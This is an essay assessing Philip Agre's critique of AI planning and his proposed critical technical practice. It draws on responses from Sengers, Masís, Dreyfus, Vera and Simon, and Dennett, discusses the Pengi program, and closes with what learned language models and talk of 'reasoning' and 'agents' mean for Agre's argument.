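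Agre does not accept that stipulating a definition settles the matter. If researchers cared only about the definition, they could publish papers about "blorts" and lose nothing. They keep the word "plan" because they also want the broad kind of success. The comparison with physics helps show where the defence holds. No physicist concludes from the formula that the person with the suitcase is resting. Likewise, Agre's argument does little to undermine a researcher who uses a planner to route a robot and makes no claim about people. But a researcher who also claims that people act by executing plans needs evidence about people.

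Miller, Galanter and Pribram belong to the latter group, since they applied their Plan to all human behaviour without having a working program. For the rest of the field, Agre relies heavily on his own experience of how colleagues talked. His experience is good evidence that researchers slipped from talking about programs to talking about people, but not of how often they did so.

### Critical technical practice

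Agre's remedy is a critical technical practice, which he hoped AI researchers would adopt. In the 1997 chapter, he writes that it would need a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in critique. Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, notes that many read it as a call for engineers to take guidance from the humanities and for research centres to focus on the ends of AI instead of its means. That reading is too mild, because Agre was at least as concerned with the means, down to the notation in a program.

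Before any programming, a planning researcher working this way would find out where the technical sense of "plan" came from and which everyday uses it excludes, and would write down their claims about the program separately from their claims about people. They would use the history to choose problems that the idea might not handle well. When the program stalled, they would consider the vocabulary as a possible cause along with the algorithm and the hardware, though they might still decide that the algorithm was to blame.

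Agre also wants researchers to judge each other's projects by how rigorously the designers struggle with the difficulties in their own designs, even if the researchers think a project's view of human nature is wrong. He wants the field to publish serious criticism even when the critic offers no new system, because otherwise many useful objections will never appear.

Warren Sack had worked in much this way before he met Agre in 1990. In *Warren Sack responds in turn*, he recalls studying PROUST, an existing AI program, as a programming language designer would. He found weaknesses in the languages it used to represent knowledge, and concluded that most of the program was a roundabout way of building an interpreter for Prolog, a logic-based language. He then wrote his own program directly in Prolog, as part of a programming environment for beginners, and tested it in several high schools. He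 was delighted to find that Agre had a phrase for what he had been doing. His case shows that describing a program in a new way can lead to a different program, although he uncovered a hidden programming language rather than philosophical assumptions.

Agre did not expect to break completely with the old methods. He and Terry Winograd, another critic who had started out in AI, each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded, and Agre concluded that both were right. He also knew that the work would be hard to sustain without colleagues, career paths and a shared language. By 1997 he thought this middle way was "probably not my own path any more", though he hoped others would take it.

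## How have readers answered the essay, and does its argument hold?

Few people have answered *The Soul Gained and Lost* in print, and those who have mostly approve of it. A reviewer of the 2005 collection found much of the book disappointing but counted Agre's chapter among its excellent papers and thought it a fine introduction to his work. The reviewer did not discuss the chapter's argument.

Phoebe Sengers, a computer scientist who combined AI with cultural theory, made more use of the essay. Sengers (1999), in *Practices for a Machine Culture*, quotes all five theses and calls Agre's method hermeneutics, meaning interpretation that looks for meanings below the surface. She also states his position more strongly than he did. In her summary, technical problems are philosophical problems, and if researchers ignore the philosophy, their impasses will probably multiply and remain unresolved.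 Agre wrote only that research "regularly" meets impasses of this kind, which leaves room for ordinary technical trouble. But Sengers's version includes a prediction that later events can test.

Masís lists the theses near the start of his 2014 article and accepts them. Nearly all of his criticism concerns Agre's 1997 book. When he put the article online again in December 2025, he added an abstract that credits Agre with "compelling technical practice to become reflexive". That is hard to reconcile with his newspaper column *Philip E. Agre contra el morbus hermeneuticus* (Masís, 2020), where he writes that one could count Agre's present followers on the fingers of one hand. He also recalls that Dietrich Dörner, a well-known German theorist of AI, shrugged when Masís insisted that Agre was important.

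Agre's wider work has had a larger response. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, says that people in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have widely adopted Agre's idea of critical technical practice. Artists have also taken it up. Sengers describes Terminal Time, a system that Michael Mateas built with two media artists. It generates historical documentaries whose ideological slant depends on the audience's reactions, to show how rigid ideological thinking is. Agre's influence was therefore strongest outside the AI research he had hoped to change.

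In the 2020 column, Masís also objects to the essay's programme, although he is on Agre's side. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he argues that people can never be aware of all their inherited prejudices, so a project to uncover them all must fail. Agre could reply that he asked for a "continually unfolding awareness", which never has to be complete. But he still faces a difficulty, because a researcher who has studied the history and meets another impasse cannot tell whether it comes from an assumption nobody has noticed yet or from a fault in the code.

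Masís adds that a chemist can safely ignore the history of chemistry, whereas the history of concepts is part of philosophy itself. This supports Agre's argument only if AI is more like philosophy than chemistry in this respect, which is what he set out to prove.

### Critics outside AI and builders inside it

In her doctoral dissertation, *Anti-Boxology*, Sengers (1998) makes an observation that could explain the silence from AI researchers. She writes that they often could not understand humanists' criticisms of AI because they lacked the background. The critics seldom knew enough about daily technical work to address it. Agre knew that work well, but he published the essay in a humanities journal.

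Some researchers were also openly hostile. A year before the essay, Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Neil Agnew published a mock fairy tale in *AI Magazine* about two nannies who endanger the babies in their care. Sengers explains that one nanny stood for situated action, the movement in AI to which Agre's programs belonged, and the other for the social study of science. The babies stood for science and representation, which is a central idea of symbolic AI. She thought the tone ruled out any useful discussion.

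Sengers thinks the earlier critique by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had a different weakness. It made researchers choose between believing in Heidegger and believing in AI, whereas Agre let them believe in both. She can hardly blame researchers for choosing AI when they had to pick one.

Sengers's dissertation is a good case for judging whether Agre's approach can work. Designers of artificial characters were building them from separate behaviours and could not get the behaviours to add up to one coherent creature. Sengers traced the trouble to a habit she called atomization, breaking a creature into modules that interact very little. She found the same habit in industrial production and psychiatric institutions. Adding more modules would not help, yet programmers need modules to understand their own code. She therefore stopped treating a character as self-contained and began treating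 it as something its designer communicates to an audience. Her program, the Expressivator, adds transitions between behaviours so that viewers can follow them as a story.

The essay's last two theses recommend this path, from an impasse through the history of an idea to a new program. But Sengers's planned user study never took place. Her case, like Warren Sack's, is stronger evidence that such an inquiry can produce a different program than that it produces a better one.

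### Pengi

Most critics have judged Agre by Pengi, which he and Chapman built eight years before the essay. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice block into it. The penguin can also stun a bee by kicking the electric fence around the maze while the bee is touching the fence, and then walk over it. Every kicked block changes the maze, and the bees are hard to predict, so a long plan soon goes out of date.

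A conventional program would keep an up-to-date list of objects, each with a name and a position, such as BEE-4 in column 7. Pengi instead represents things by their role in what the penguin is doing, as in "the-bee-I-am-attacking". Agre called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for pointing words such as "this" and "here". Different bees can fill the same role at different times, and the program treats them alike.

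Suppose a bee starts to chase the penguin. The bee now fills the role of "the bee that is chasing me," and a rule makes the penguin run. If the penguin reaches a block with the bee on the far side, another rule can make it kick the block. If the bee stops chasing, the first rule no longer applies and another takes over. With ten bees and forty blocks, a program that considered every pairing of a bee with a block would have to check four hundred pairs. Pengi's rules refer only to the bee and the block that matter at the moment, though its visual system still has to find them.

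Agre and Chapman (1987) claimed that their program, Pengi, engaged in "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. They also wrote that nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans. Ten years later, in a passage that Masís quotes, Agre said that Pengi "does not understand what it is doing", and that no computer had ever understood what it was doing to any significant degree.

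### Did Pengi solve the problem of relevance?

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) agrees with much of the essay's history, although he does not discuss the essay itself. He writes that the founders of AI had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme, using Hobbes's idea that reasoning is calculation, Descartes's mental representations, and Kant's idea that concepts are rules. His agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Agre had learned from him. Dreyfus also had good reason to like Pengi, since he thought his 1986 talk on Heidegger at the MIT laboratory had helped to inspire it.

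Dreyfus concedes that Agre had understood one point in Heidegger better than he had. Heidegger calls a tool in use "ready-to-hand". Dreyfus had taken this term to describe a class of objects, such as hammers and doors, but he came to agree with Agre that it describes possibilities for action. Someone leaving a room absorbed in thought, for example, notices only the way out, not the door as an object.

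But Dreyfus thought Pengi captured too little of this, and he called the approach a dead end. When a block with a certain function is near the penguin, the program follows a rule about what to do. It has no skill and learns nothing from the outcome. Its designers had decided in advance what could be relevant, so Dreyfus wrote that Agre "finesses rather than solves the frame problem".

The criticism is fair, because a person who has played for a month notices things that a beginner does not, and Pengi will never improve in this way. But it doesn't show that Agre failed at what he attempted, and Dreyfus acknowledges that Agre never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being. Pengi supports the modest claim that philosophical criticism can lead to a new technical agenda, but it does not show that the new agenda will get past the impasse that prompted it.

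Masís doubts that any program could reproduce human existence as Heidegger describes it. On Heidegger's account, people have to make something of their lives as they live them, so their existence is not a fixed set of properties or a program that hardware could run. Masís argues that programming can only deal with particular things and their properties, and that anything that could be programmed would not be Heidegger's deeper structure of existence. This makes his conclusion true largely by definition. No possible machine could count against it, and an engineer could not use it to predict any particular failure. His narrower complaint in the 2020 column is more useful. He argues that Agre, by turning actions into hyphenated items such as "the-door-I-am-opening", made objects of them again and did not fully escape the mentalism he attacked.

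### The reply from symbolic AI

Two years before the essay, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI whose ideas Agre criticised, replied to the situated-action programme in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993), written with the psychologist Alonso Vera. They thank Agre for comments on a draft. They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to refer to something. By that definition, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is an ordinary symbol. If referring to different bees disqualified it, they argue, everyday words such as "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. An earlier program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, had used the same type of description, such as the largest disk not yet on the goal peg.

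They were also unimpressed by the task, because Pengi controls a single penguin and all the information it needs is on the screen. Vera and two colleagues had already modelled an expert player of Super Mario Bros. 3 in Soar, a standard symbolic system, using roles such as "closest-enemy". They saw no need for a new theoretical paradigm.

Chapman had already tried to show that the approach was not limited to video games. His program Blockhead had to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", the kind of puzzle planners were designed to solve. To check whether a block was free to move, Blockhead put one visual marker on it and ran another up to the top of the stack. If the markers met, nothing was on top of the block; otherwise, Blockhead removed the top block and tried again. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to criticism of such systems by the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, maintained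 that activity does not require plans and does not necessarily benefit from them. Vera and Simon replied that the markers were internal representations too.

Vera and Simon are right that Agre and Chapman's idea could be used in a symbolic program, and their Mario player is good evidence. But they define a symbol so broadly that it would be difficult to build a purposeful machine without one. The exchange fits Agre's complaint that colleagues could redescribe any alternative in the old vocabulary. It doesn't undermine his historical account, since symbolic AI could descend from Descartes even if Pengi were thoroughly symbolic.

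Vera and Simon agreed with Dreyfus on one point, the importance of learning. They said learning was the hardest part of modelling a game player, and Dreyfus's main objection to Pengi was that it did not learn.

### Dennett's more cheerful view

Seven years before the essay, Dennett also called AI largely philosophy, but he thought this was good for philosophy. He compared AI projects to thought experiments that have to run on a computer. He said that philosophers are rarely disappointed by their own thought experiments, while AI researchers are disappointed all the time because their systems fail. He thought even failed programs could help philosophers of mind, just as mediocre novels help literary theorists, because their faults are so plain.

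Agre also valued failed programs, but he and Dennett would explain the failures differently. Dennett considers the frame problem AI's most valuable contribution to philosophy, because generations of philosophers had overlooked it. Plato came close when he compared knowledge to birds in an aviary, where a man may own the birds and still have to catch the right one. But philosophers cared about certainty and gave little thought to finding the right piece of knowledge in time. Dreyfus, however, thinks Heidegger had already seen the problem in Descartes's picture of a world of meaningless facts to which the mind assigns values.

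Dreyfus's account fits the essay's third thesis, that impasses come from tensions inside inherited philosophies. Dennett's account fits it only partly, because although the old philosophy left something out, researchers found the gap by building machines, without studying the history first. Dennett describes their attitude as "Build it and see".

### The test posed by machine learning

Researchers have since built learned models, which are neural networks that acquire their abilities from examples instead of from rules that programmers write. By 2026 they could converse on almost any subject, write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Marvin Minsky, who founded the MIT laboratory, had once proposed giving programs a description of a typical birthday party so that they would know what is normally relevant at one. Dreyfus replied that a program would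 then need a further description to recognise which situation it was in. A language model can discuss a birthday party sensibly even though nobody has written such a description for it.

Most of the people who built these models did not begin by examining the history of their concepts. This is strong evidence against Sengers's prediction that impasses would multiply if researchers ignored the philosophy behind them, and it weakens the practical case for the essay's fifth thesis. Agre may still be right that understanding an impasse takes more than technical research, but researchers can evidently get past one with technical research alone.

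Agre's own technical proposals hold up less well. In the 1997 book, as Masís reports, Agre recommended giving an agent the simplest machinery and the least knowledge that would account for its activity. He also argued that the general-purpose ability AI was aiming for "simply cannot be realized" through search, simulated plans and similar representations. Learned models have since become very general by using enormous networks and vast amounts of text. A language model that only takes in and produces text has even less of a body or a location than Pengi, which controlled a penguin. If separating the mind from its surroundings had been the main obstacle, such models should have run into it early.

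A defender of Agre can answer that the obstacles belonged to symbolic AI and gave way once researchers stopped trying to write knowledge down as explicit rules, as one would expect if an inherited idea of knowledge was at fault. This reply has some merit, but computers also became far faster and data far more plentiful over the same period, so the success of learned models does not show whether new ideas or greater resources made the difference. The earlier history suggests that new ideas alone were not enough. In the 1980s Dennett was already describing a wave of enthusiasm for neural networks, but in 2007 Dreyfus still called the frame problem unsolved.

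Later successes in AI do little to undermine the essay's first two theses, about where AI's ideas came from and what researchers did with them, because they cannot change the history of symbolic AI. Learned models may have philosophical origins too. Latour and Teil, for example, named their word-association machine after the philosopher David Hume. But if learned models have such origins and overcame the old obstacles anyway, researchers can't predict much about which programs will fail from their philosophical origins alone.

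### "Reasoning" and "agent"

Agre's argument about vocabulary is his best remaining defence. Blackwell sees the danger Agre described in current talk of "reasoning" models and "agentic AI". He argues that language models are "purely imitative", copying human text while appearing to describe the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with models that prove new theorems, but his doubts about the labels do not depend on it.

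The word "agent" was already hard to define in the 1990s. Sengers noted that any strict definition tends either to exclude cats and insects or to include toasters and thermometers. She concluded that "agent" is a metaphor, which people use when they find it helpful, or attractive to funders, to think of a program as an independent and partly intelligent being. An engineer can use the metaphor to design a program that acts without constant supervision, without settling whether the program has purposes of its own.

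The word "reasoning" fits AI better now than when programmers typed REASON into a program that could do very little. People need to reason to prove a difficult theorem, so it is natural to use the same word when a model proves one. But it is uncertain whether the steps the model writes out are the ones that produced its answer. It learned the language of reasoning from text by people, so it could write convincing steps even if something else determined the answer. Agre's argument about plans raises the same doubt. With a learned model, a researcher can investigate this directly by changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes.
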